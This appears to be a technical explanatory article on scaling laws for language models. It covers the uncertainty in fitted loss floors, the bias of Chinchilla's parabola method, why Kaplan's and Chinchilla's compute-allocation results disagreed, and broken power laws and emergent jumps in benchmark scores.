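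### How branch and bound gives a guaranteed range

Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of parameter settings at once, to find how far the near-optimal fits can disagree. They first rewrite each term A/x^α as C·r^s, where C is the term's value at the smallest measured scale x_min, r = e^(−α), and s = ln(x/x_min). Since s is never negative on the data, raising E, C or r never lowers the predicted loss at any measured point.

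This makes it easy to bound the predictions of every curve in a "box" of settings, which allows a range of values for each parameter. Setting every parameter to its lowest value gives the lowest predictions, and setting every parameter to its highest gives the highest. Suppose a box allows E between 1.5 and 1.6 and C between 0.8 and 0.9. At the smallest scale, every curve in the box predicts a loss between 2.3 and 2.5. If the measured loss there is 2.0, every curve misses it by at least 0.3. Combining these minimum misses over all the data points gives a lower limit on the fitting error anywhere in the box.

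If that limit is worse than the best fit found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation. The search ends when no remaining box could improve the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. An ordinary local search cannot rule out such an improvement.

A similar search finds the highest forecast among the near-optimal fits. At each step, the algorithm takes the box that allows the highest loss at the target scale. It discards the box if no near-optimal fit can lie in it, and otherwise splits it. The search stops when the box it takes contains only fits within a slightly looser tolerance. The highest prediction in that box is an upper limit on the forecast of every near-optimal fit. A matching search for the lowest forecast gives the lower limit, and a forecaster can report the whole range instead of one curve's forecast.

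In the artificial example, each limit took less than a minute to compute. But the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and guaranteed ranges for the five-parameter formula at tight tolerances required more computation than the researchers had available. Their ranges for the real data are therefore not guaranteed. The method also treats each measured loss as exact, although retraining the same model with a different random seed would give a slightly different loss.

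The guarantee covers only curves in the assumed family, and the artificial example lies outside it. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated those data from two power laws joined at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations, with an exponent of 0.47 before the join and 0.33 after it. Their formula gives a true loss of 0.045 at 3 × 10^23 operations, far below the guaranteed range of 0.120 to 0.239. The true curve becomes less steep once and then keeps falling at the new rate. A power law with a floor can approximate that bend only by levelling off, so all the near-optimal fits include a floor that does not exist. Even the most optimistic of these fits predicts that reaching a loss of 0.120 takes about 19 times as much compute as it does on the true curve.

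### When the floor decides a comparison

An uncertain floor can also change which of two designs looks better. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares independent estimates of the same scaling law, each based on 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agree well near the data but diverge farther out, mainly because the estimated floor varies widely from sample to sample. The paper warns that ranking models by extrapolating far enough eventually amounts to ranking their estimated floors, which are unreliable until the loss begins to level off.

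The researchers encountered this problem when comparing two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Both use normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, but pre-norm models apply it before each sublayer and post-norm models apply it after. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and tested those laws on models with 134 million.

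If each version had its own floor, post-norm appeared to win at scales beyond those tested, but if both shared one floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The two assumptions gave about equally good predictions for the held-out models, so the test did not show which assumption was right. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it did better at scales near those tested and was easier to tune. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a design now, but they don't establish which version would win at much larger scales.

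### A case that a wider range settled

An analyst can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by measuring farther out. In *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, Osei (2026) simulated a programme that divides a limited budget among people in two groups. It uses predictions of each person's benefit and requires the predicted benefit per head to be equal in both groups. Because the predictions contain errors, the true benefits per head can still differ. Osei measured how this gap grows with the size of the errors, σ.

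She first ran the simulation 100 times at each of 16 values of σ from 0 to 3, and compared five formulas.

| Formula for the gap | Fitted for σ from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| c·σ | Close to the data, though worse than the levelling-off curves |
| c·√σ | Rejected, with an error ten times that of the alternatives |
| c·σ^p | p ≈ 0.97, almost a straight line |
| c·σ/(k + σ) | Better, but with k ≈ 16 |
| c·(1 − e^(−σ/τ)) | Better, but with τ ≈ 8.3 |

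The last two formulas level off, and k and τ set how soon. Both fitted values lay far outside the tested range. The better fits were therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, because a curve that bent slowly without levelling off could have produced the same data.

Osei then extended the range to σ = 20, with 60 runs at each of ten values. The straight line's error was now 30 times that of the best formula, the last one in the table. That formula's estimate of τ fell to 3.95, less than half the earlier estimate and well inside the new range. A fit to both sets of runs gave a ceiling of 0.155. On that curve the gap is 0.083 at σ = 3 and 0.154 at σ = 20, whereas a straight line from zero through the σ = 3 value would give 0.55 at σ = 20.

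She also had reason to expect a ceiling before taking any measurements. A person's share of an allocation must be between none and all of it, so the gap cannot grow without limit as predictions get worse. This ruled out the straight line for very large errors, but she needed the wider range of measurements to find where the gap began to level off.

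## How approximate formulas bias the planning of training runs

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must decide how to divide it between model size and training data. Compute is roughly 6ND, so doubling the model size N halves the number of tokens D the budget allows. Developers find the best division at small budgets and extrapolate it to budgets a thousand or more times larger. The usual method relies on an approximate formula. Researchers can measure its bias by simulating training runs from a formula they chose, because they then know the true best division.

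If the Chinchilla formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β is true, the best division follows from it. At a fixed budget C, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, the gain from a slightly larger model exactly offsets the loss from slightly less data. Solving for the best model size N* and the best number of tokens D* gives

N* ∝ C^a with a = β/(α + β), and D* ∝ C^b with b = α/(α + β).

If α equals β, both should grow as the square root of compute.

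### The parabola method

The Chinchilla paper estimated these exponents in three ways, and its second method became the most popular. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. For each of several compute budgets, an analyst trains models of different sizes that all use the whole budget. Plotted against log N, the losses at each budget form a U. The analyst fits a parabola to each U, takes the model size at its lowest point as N*, and fits a power law through these minima. The method needs only polynomial fits and a linear regression, but the U is not a true parabola.

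To see the consequence, let u = ln(N/N*), the distance from the best model size on a log scale. At any fixed budget, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + k·(e^(−αu)/α + e^(βu)/β),

where k is the common value of αA/N^α and βB/D^β at the optimum. Expanding this around u = 0 gives

L = constant + k(α + β)·[u²/2 − (α − β)u³/6 + …].

The u² term is a parabola. The u³ term makes the U lopsided and vanishes only if α = β. If α is larger, loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones, and the best-fitting parabola has its minimum too far towards large models. For 15 sizes spaced evenly on a log scale, from 1/m to m times the optimum, least squares shifts the minimum by roughly

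δ ≈ 0.114·(α − β)·(ln m)².

With the Chinchilla paper's exponents (0.34 and 0.28) and m = 8, δ is 0.03. The analyst would choose a model about 3% too large and train it on about 3% too few tokens.

The budget C affects only k and the constant, and neither moves the parabola's minimum, so the shift is the same at every budget. On log axes, the line of minima therefore has the correct slope, but its intercept is too high by δ.

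### Simulations without noise

Czech and colleagues, most of whom work at the Open Athena AI Foundation, simulated this procedure with no measurement error. They used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, with 15 model sizes at each, and centred every grid of sizes exactly on the true optimum. They then extrapolated to 10^24 operations. The web version of the study, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, gives these errors in the predicted optimal number of tokens:

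| Grid, either side of the optimum | α = β = 0.31 | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 (Chinchilla) | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 4 times | 0 | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| 8 times | 0 | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 16 times | 0 | −5.1% | −23.1% |

With the Chinchilla exponents and a grid of 8 times, the method predicts 3.92 trillion tokens, while the true optimum is 4.04 trillion. The fitted minima still lie exactly on a straight line, so the final regression has an R-squared of 1 and zero-width error bars, and adding more budgets would not reveal the bias. A narrower grid would reduce it, but would also make the minimum harder to find when losses are noisy.

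The last column is an extreme case for language models. In the published exponents that Czech and colleagues collected, the ratio β/α for text models is mostly between 0.8 and 1.4. One text estimate is 2.7, but it comes from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study, whose exponents later work revised. Ratios near 2 or above occur for other kinds of models, such as 3.4 for a protein model.

### Grids centred in the wrong place

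Analysts do not know the optimum before they run the experiment, so their grids are usually off centre. The U is lopsided around any point other than its minimum, even when α equals β. If every grid is centred on three times the optimal number of tokens, the method overestimates that number on the symmetric surface by 4.0% with a grid of 2 times, 2.6% with 8 times and 1.5% with 16 times. Here narrower grids do worse, so no single width avoids both biases. On the Chinchilla exponents, the two biases nearly cancel at 16 times, leaving an error of 0.2%.

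An error that changes with the budget is more serious, because it tilts the fitted line and makes the error grow the further the line is extrapolated. Czech and colleagues also tested a grid whose centre drifted from the true optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimal tokens at the largest. At 10^24 operations, the overestimate was 6.9% on the Chinchilla exponents with a grid of 8 times, and 35% on the most asymmetric surface with a grid of 2 times. The grids plotted in the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek papers are visibly off centre by varying amounts, though Czech and colleagues do not estimate how much error this caused in each study.

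### What a wrong division costs

Loss is nearly flat around the optimum, so a small error in the division wastes little compute. The wasted share is about (α + β)δ²/2, from the expansion above. An error of 2.9% in tokens wastes about 0.03% of the budget, and even the 23% error wastes about 2%.

Larger errors may occur in practice. Czech and colleagues read the data points off a plot in Meta's Llama 3 paper and compared the parabola method with a direct fit of the Chinchilla formula. At the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used for the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did. If the direct fit is right, using the higher count would waste 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million).

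That comparison is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true optimum for Llama 3. In a simulated Llama 3 experiment with a narrow, drifting grid, the waste was only 0.2%, so the real data must contain larger problems than the simulated data. The two methods nearly agreed once the researchers removed points far from the centre and budgets whose losses didn't form a clear U.

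### Fitting the whole formula

The proposed replacement fits all five parameters without a parabola. Once α and β are fixed, the Chinchilla formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three exactly. That leaves only α and β to search over. Czech and colleagues call this method VPNLS (variable projection with non-negative least squares).

The smaller search is also much easier. In a five-parameter search, the fitting error can be about 10^11 times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others, and an optimizer may stop before finding accurate values for the insensitive ones. In the two-parameter search, that ratio falls to about 11. Without noise, VPNLS recovered all five parameters almost perfectly. In 9,216 noisy fits per method on the most asymmetric surface with a drifting grid, the worst error in the exponent a was 716%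 for the parabola method, 44% for the Chinchilla paper's five-parameter fit from many starting points, and 34% for VPNLS.

These tests used data generated from the Chinchilla formula, so they show that VPNLS works when that formula is right. Czech and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and it may well be false. *Skaling* (2026) uses Chinchilla's exponents but joins the model-size and data terms differently, and its formula had lower errors in most of the paper's extrapolation tests.

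### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-known disagreement about how to divide compute between model size and data was much larger than any bias the parabola produces at realistic settings. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while the Chinchilla paper put it at C^0.50 in 2022. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with a thousand times as much compute would train a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much data. Under Chinchilla's rule, the developer would increase both about 32 times. Developers used Kaplan's rule to size GPT-3 and several later models. The Chinchilla team then trained a smaller model on more data, and it outperformed larger models that had used similar compute.

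Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into the vectors a model works with. Using the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper, Pearce and Song estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3),

where N excludes embeddings. Embeddings make up half the total when N is 10 million, but only about 5% when N is a billion. A power law in total parameters is therefore a curve in N, and its slope on log axes is steeper at small scales.

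Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and simulated loss curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting embeddings, which is roughly Kaplan's range. A power law fitted to the best of these models had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used in the formula. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. For these models, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

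The choice of formula contributed to the error. Kaplan's team fitted a power law, but they had left some parameters out of their count, which bent the relation away from a power law. The fit gave the closest power law for a range of small models, and it was wrong for large ones. Counting all parameters would have removed the bend, and sampling only large models would have made it negligible.

Another fault of Kaplan's formula for loss against compute was that it left out the floor. Its exponent was 0.057, compared with 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla's formula, which has a floor. When Pearce and Song fitted the floorless formula to their simulated data, again without embeddings, they got 0.066 to 0.069. So most of the apparent disagreement disappears when both exponents describe the same kind of curve over the same range. In the simulation, the floorless formula also fitted better than the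 one with a floor at small scales when embeddings were excluded, so Kaplan's team would have had little reason to add a floor based on the fit alone.

### How much came from training

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more compute and trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They first copied Kaplan's setup as closely as they could, then corrected it step by step on two text datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. They estimated each minimum by interpolating between the measured losses, so the parabola bias did not affect their estimates.

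| Setup | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | R-squared of the two fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.998, 0.999 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.998, 0.998 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.994, 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.999, 0.998 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.998, 0.997 |

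The last layer turns a model's internal state into predictions of the next token. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for large models and 90% for small ones. Warmup is the early phase of training in which the learning rate, the size of each update, rises gradually. In Kaplan's setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small models should have trained on in total. Small models therefore used too much data, which made the best model size appear to grow too quickly. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed little, although the Chinchilla paper had suggested that Kaplan's failure to do so was to blame.

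The last-layer correction accounts for roughly 40% to 50% of the fall in the exponent between the first and last rows, the warmup correction for about 30%, and tuning for the rest. These shares would change if the corrections came in a different order. R-squared did not indicate the error at any stage, since it was at least 0.998 when the exponent was most wrong and almost the same after all the corrections.

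The two explanations only partly agree. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 came from a later adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed per update. Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, and in their simulation parameter counting alone was enough. Porian and colleagues explained the larger gap between 0.88 and Chinchilla's exponent, and found that warmup mattered as well. When they used tuned settings but restored Kaplan's warmup and compute counting, the exponent was 0.72. Porian and colleagues' training runs are better evidence about the size of each cause, because Pearce and Song relied on a simulation and very small models. But Porian and colleagues also worked well below Chinchilla's scale, and all their corrections matter less as models grow.

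### Checks of Chinchilla's own fit

The Chinchilla paper's third method fitted the five-parameter formula directly. According to Pearce and Song, the published constants imply a model-size exponent of 0.46, below the paper's headline figure of 0.50. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and found that the published formula did not fit them. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, since intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs and the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500.

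Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to an optimizer that stopped too early and to rounding of the published parameters. Their own fit implied an exponent of 0.51, which agreed with the paper's other two methods. It raised β from 0.285 to 0.366, slightly above their α of 0.348. The simulations of the parabola method used the original exponents, so this correction affects them too. With the corrected exponents, the approximation for δ gives an error of about 0.9% for an 8× grid, toward too many tokens instead of too few.

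Even this exponent depends on how the analyst fits the formula. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the reconstructed runs, all below 10^21 operations, and obtained 0.57 when they minimized squared errors in loss and 0.56 when they used the logarithm of loss. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.57 instead of 0.51 makes the recommended model about 50% larger. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit fitting details needed to reproduce the result. The spread that Mlodozeniec and Frei measured among near-optimal fits adds to this uncertainty.

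The parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were uncertain too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the 50 models' sizes from their published dimensions and found that every one differed from the reported figure, by up to 15.2%. The discrepancies hardly affected the fit, and the recommended ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

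Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor left α almost unchanged, because rescaling the input of a power law does not change its exponent. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters, up to about 40 million, produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. An added constant matters more for small models and so bends the curve, much as leaving out the embeddings did in Kaplan's study. They conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their tests support this for errors in the parameter counts, but all the tests used the same loss formula, so they could not detect an error in the formula itself.

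*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Kaplan's and Chinchilla's loss formulas only to runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted runs with other ratios. Chinchilla's formula had an average R-squared of 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50. The statistical uncertainty of their predictions was almost identical, at 0.048 and 0.049, but the actual errors were typically 0.242 and 0.366. The paper attributes Kaplan's poor result to bias, caused partly by the optimizer sometimes failing to move two of the formula's parameters from their starting values. Chinchilla's typical error was smaller, but still about five times its estimated uncertainty.

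## Scaling curves that bend or change direction

Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas both describe a loss that falls more and more slowly as scale increases. Many measured curves have other shapes. A model may do no better than guessing until it has seen enough data, and then improve quickly. Its loss may also fall, rise and fall again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that no power law can follow either shape.

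The slope of y = E + A/x^α is −αA/x^(α+1), which is negative at every scale, so the curve never turns upwards. The slope also gets closer to zero as x grows, so the curve never starts flat and then steepens. Yet flat starts are common, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025).

### Four formulas, from M1 to M4

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) compares three existing formulas with one it proposes. In these formulas, y is a model's error or loss, and x is usually the amount of training data.

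| Name | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = A/x^α | A sets the level, and α sets how fast y falls |
| M2 | y = E + A/x^α | E is a floor |
| M3 | y = A·(1/x + g)^α | g puts the floor at A·g^α and makes the curve level off around x = 1/g |
| M4 | (y − E)/(G − y)^s = A/x^α | G is the result of random guessing, and s controls how long the curve stays near it |

Caballero and colleagues also use the name M3 for E + A/(x + d)^α, where d is roughly the scale at which improvement begins. That version looks flat at first on log axes, but on ordinary axes it is steepest at the start.

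M4 comes from a weighted average of the guessing level and the floor,

y = [w/(1 + w)]·G + [1/(1 + w)]·E, with w = A/x^α.

As x grows, w shrinks and y moves from near G to near E. Solving for w gives (y − E)/(G − y) = A/x^α, which is M4 with s = 1. Setting s to 0 gives M2, so if the data follow a power law throughout, the only drawback of using M4 is having one more parameter to estimate.

For example, let G = 1, E = 0, s = 1, A = 10,000 and α = 2. The error is then 0.99 at x = 10, 0.50 at x = 100 and 0.01 at x = 1,000, which is a decreasing logistic curve in log x. M4 can therefore describe a slow start, but the error it predicts still falls at every scale.

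Alabdulmohsin and colleagues first tried the formulas on a problem with a known minimum error. They trained a simple classifier on data with 20% of the labels flipped, so its error could not go below 20%. The error stayed near chance at first, dropped quickly, and then approached the minimum as a power law. M2 predicted the later errors well only if the researchers discarded all the data from before the power-law stage, while M4 predicted them well with or without that data.

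They also found that the best-fitting parameters need not give the best forecast. For one image model, M2 curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly coincided on runs of up to 500 million training examples. An exponent of 0.24 fit those runs best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions between 1 and 2 billion examples. Halving the error above the floor takes about 18 times as many examples with an exponent of 0.24, and about 6 times as many with 0.40.

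M4 extrapolated best in more than 70% of 72 image-classification tasks. On language-model loss, it was only slightly better than M2, as expected where the data already follow a power law. On ten tests from a language benchmark, it did about as well as M3. These extrapolation tests were fairly easy because the researchers fitted each formula to the lower half of the range and predicted the upper half, so no forecast went beyond twice the largest fitted scale.

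### The broken power law

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that joins any number of power laws smoothly, end to end:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ).

The product runs over the breaks, where one power law changes to the next. The constant a is the limit that y approaches as x grows, b sets the overall level, and c₀ is the exponent of the first power law. For each break, dᵢ is the scale at which it occurs, cᵢ is the amount it adds to the exponent, and fᵢ sets its width, with small values giving a sharp corner. Without any breaks, the formula is M2. Each break adds three parameters, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine.

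Take a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.1, and a single break with d₁ = 1,000, c₁ = 0.4 and f₁ = 0.5. The formula becomes

y = x^(−0.1) · (1 + (x/1,000)²)^(−0.2).

| x | First power law, x^(−0.1) | Factor from the break | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 1.000 | 0.794 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.998 | 0.630 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.871 | 0.436 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.397 | 0.158 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.050 |

The break has almost no effect far below x = 1,000, but far above it the factor is close to (x/1,000)^(−0.4), so y falls as x^(−0.5). A power law drawn through the exact values at x = 10 and x = 100 would give a forecast of 0.314 at x = 100,000, six times the true value. If c₁ were −0.3, y would rise after the break as x^0.2, and a second break could turn it down again, which is how the formula represents double descent.

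The broken power law extrapolated best on 69% of the same 72 image tasks, and M4 on 14%. On 20 language tasks, the broken power law was best on 15, and no other formula was best on more than two. The margins varied widely. Caballero and colleagues measure error on a log scale, where 0.01 means about 1%. For one model tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, the error was 0.007 for the broken power law and 0.031 for M4. But on a unit-conversion task, the broken power law's error was 0.011, about seven times M3's error of 0.0015.

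The broken power law gave the best forecasts on 15 of the 18 ImageNet tasks but on only 8 of the 18 tasks from another image dataset, Caltech101. The forecasts for Caltech101 were generally worse with every formula, and their errors were less certain. This is consistent with some of the extra parameters fitting noise. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so analysts have to limit the number. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the last few points of the fitted range and choosing the number of breaks that predicts them best.

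They also think it fairly likely that some variant of the broken power law is the "true" form of many scaling curves. Good forecasts are weak evidence for this, because a formula that can approximate any smooth curve could also forecast well if the true relation had a different form.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a broken power law predicted benchmark accuracy no better than a simple one. The researchers fitted both to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. Both were off by less than three percentage points on average. The simple power law was slightly more accurate, and its accuracy depended less on where the researchers divided fitted runs from held-out ones. However, they had dropped all runs that scored less than five points above guessing, which removed the flat start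 of the curve, one of the main features a broken power law is meant to capture.

### Several inputs at once

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, published by Caballero and other colleagues in May 2026, extends the broken power law to several inputs at once, such as model size, amount of training data, number of training steps and learning rate. A break is then a line or surface in the space of inputs. With two inputs, it might lie wherever model size times training steps equals a certain number.

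Like Chinchilla's formula, the unified formula adds up separate terms for limited model size and limited data. It also caps losses at a level a, such as the loss from random guessing, by replacing a term Q with 1/(1/Q + 1/a), which is close to Q when Q is far below a and close to a when Q is far above it. To represent overfitting and badly chosen settings, the formula adds rising terms to falling ones. For example, a learning rate can be too low or too high, and the sum of a falling and a rising power law gives the U-shaped curve needed to represent this.

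The paper tests the formula on 23 image tasks and 9 language tasks, mostly with data from earlier studies. The held-out points are runs from the same experiments as the fitted ones. In most image tasks the runs differ in amount of data and number of training steps, and in most language tasks they differ in model size and number of steps or tokens. In three tasks they differ in three inputs at once. The next table lists some of the errors on held-out points, again on a log scale. The older formula is Chinchilla's or an extension of it to repeated data. The reduced versions are the unified formula with some of its caps and sums removed.

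| Held-out data | Older formula | Best reduced version | Unified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, three inputs | 0.254 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Bird pictures, three inputs | 0.265 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Language, three inputs | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Loss in the Chinchilla paper's runs | 0.0172 | 0.0044 | 0.0038 |
| LAMBADA language test, same runs | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

The unified formula extrapolated best in 14 of the 23 image tasks and 8 of the 9 language tasks. The reduced versions achieve most of its gain over the older formula. The paper also proves that all these versions can approximate the same curves given enough breaks, so the remaining gain comes from the unified formula's assumptions about how limits and caps combine, not from greater flexibility. Such assumptions can improve a forecast if they happen to match the real relation.

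The researchers tested how much data a formula with so many parameters needs by varying the number of fitted points from 9 to 900 on sparse parity, a task in which a small network learns whether an odd or even number of four particular bits, out of 40, are switched on. They report accurate extrapolation from few points, but they show it only in plots, without giving the error for each number of points. In their other plots of this task, each point is an average over more than 100 training runs. Nine such points would take more than 900 runs, so the result does not mean that nine single runs would be enough.

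### Bends beyond the data

The main objection to all these formulas is that an analyst cannot infer a bend that does not yet show in the data. In the worked example, the break at x = 1,000 lowers y by only 0.2% at x = 100, which ordinary noise would hide. With a sharper break (f₁ = 0.1), the effect at x = 100 would be about four parts in a trillion.

Caballero and colleagues accept this limit and have tried to measure it. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 examples. The broken power law predicted the rest of the curve accurately only if the fitted points extended to at least 720 examples. Even when they used noise-free points generated from the fitted curve, they had to include points up to 415 examples to predict the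 rest. If a break is sharp enough, even unlimited runs at smaller scales will not reveal it. They add that no current method can extrapolate past a further sharp break well beyond the data.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* reports that its formula accurately extrapolated results on sparse parity, even though training on that task shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. According to the paper, the fitted points must come close enough to each break somewhere in the space of inputs. An analyst may be able to meet this condition with little compute. If a break depends on model size times training steps, long runs of small models could locate it, and the formula would then give its position for large models. This does not help with a break that no run within the compute budget comes near.

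### Benchmark scores

Developers usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but scores on individual tasks are often less regular than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models of different sizes. In the best case, a task's score has a straight-line relationship with a transformed version of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely followed such a line. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or had no clear trend.

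Researchers compare models trained on different data by measuring their losses on the same validation text, and the choice of that text can reverse the comparison. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the two groups followed the same curve when the validation text was C4, but the models trained on C4 looked much better when the validation text was computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better when the validation text was C4 and worse when it was code.

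The trend could also change with the setup. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and they show three on which the results differed. In one study, CommonsenseQA scores changed direction as loss fell, but they followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one study seemed to show no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

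A better formula could fix some of these failures but not others. If a score jumps along an S-curve, the analyst can add an S-curve to the candidate set. For the BoolQ result, the analyst needed a wider range of models. If models trained on different texts have the same loss but different scores, no curve based on loss alone can be right for all of them, because it gives only one score for each loss. The analyst has to include the training data as another input or keep it fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that keeping it fixed works, since loss then corresponds to capability even across different architectures.

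Lourie and colleagues also point to structural breaks, where the function that describes small models does not apply to large ones. Results from small models alone then cannot predict results from large ones, the same limit that Caballero and colleagues found for addition. Lourie and colleagues call these scaling laws unreliable under current practice, but say that better ways of measuring and estimating them may overcome the difficulties.

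*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) changes the test as well as the curve. It adds hints to benchmark questions, which can give useful scores for models too small to solve the questions unaided. In the simplest version, accuracy is an S-curve in β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is model scale and H is the amount of hint. A larger hint can make up for a smaller model, so an analyst can use small models' scores with hints to predict large models' scores without hints. The full formula also allows accuracy to stay flat up to some point and then rise.

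Other researchers use a program to search for a formula, or train a neural network to extend the curve, instead of choosing a formula by hand. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that such a network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. It argues that no simple family can cover all the ways scores change with scale. Its results support that, but they also show that a simple family can have a small average error even if it has the wrong shape for some tasks.

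### Jumps and scoring metrics

Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps in benchmark scores reflect sudden changes in the models. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their argument that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics can make a smooth improvement look sudden.

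Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The score would stay near zero and then rise sharply, even if p improved steadily. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, pooling easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold.

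If the metric is the cause, an analyst can fit a simple curve to p and convert the forecast into a score, but the conversion magnifies errors. A forecast of 0.95 for p gives a score of 60%, and 0.97 gives 74%.

Some jumps remain under other metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined partly trained models on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between predicted probabilities and the truth. All three improved sharply once the model's training loss fell below a certain level, so marking answers simply right or wrong cannot be the whole explanation. The result is weaker evidence against the broader claim about nonlinear metrics, because the correct-answer probability and the Brier score are continuous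 but still nonlinear functions of the log-probabilities that training improves.

Other papers also give evidence of real jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, though only for small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and models' internal representations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes a similar view. Researchers still cannot say in general which jumps in behaviour come from a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

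Chance differences between training runs can also produce jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results could fall into two clusters, successes and failures. As models grew, the chance of success changed gradually, but a single series of models could show either a smooth trend or a jump. This was also true with continuous measures of loss.

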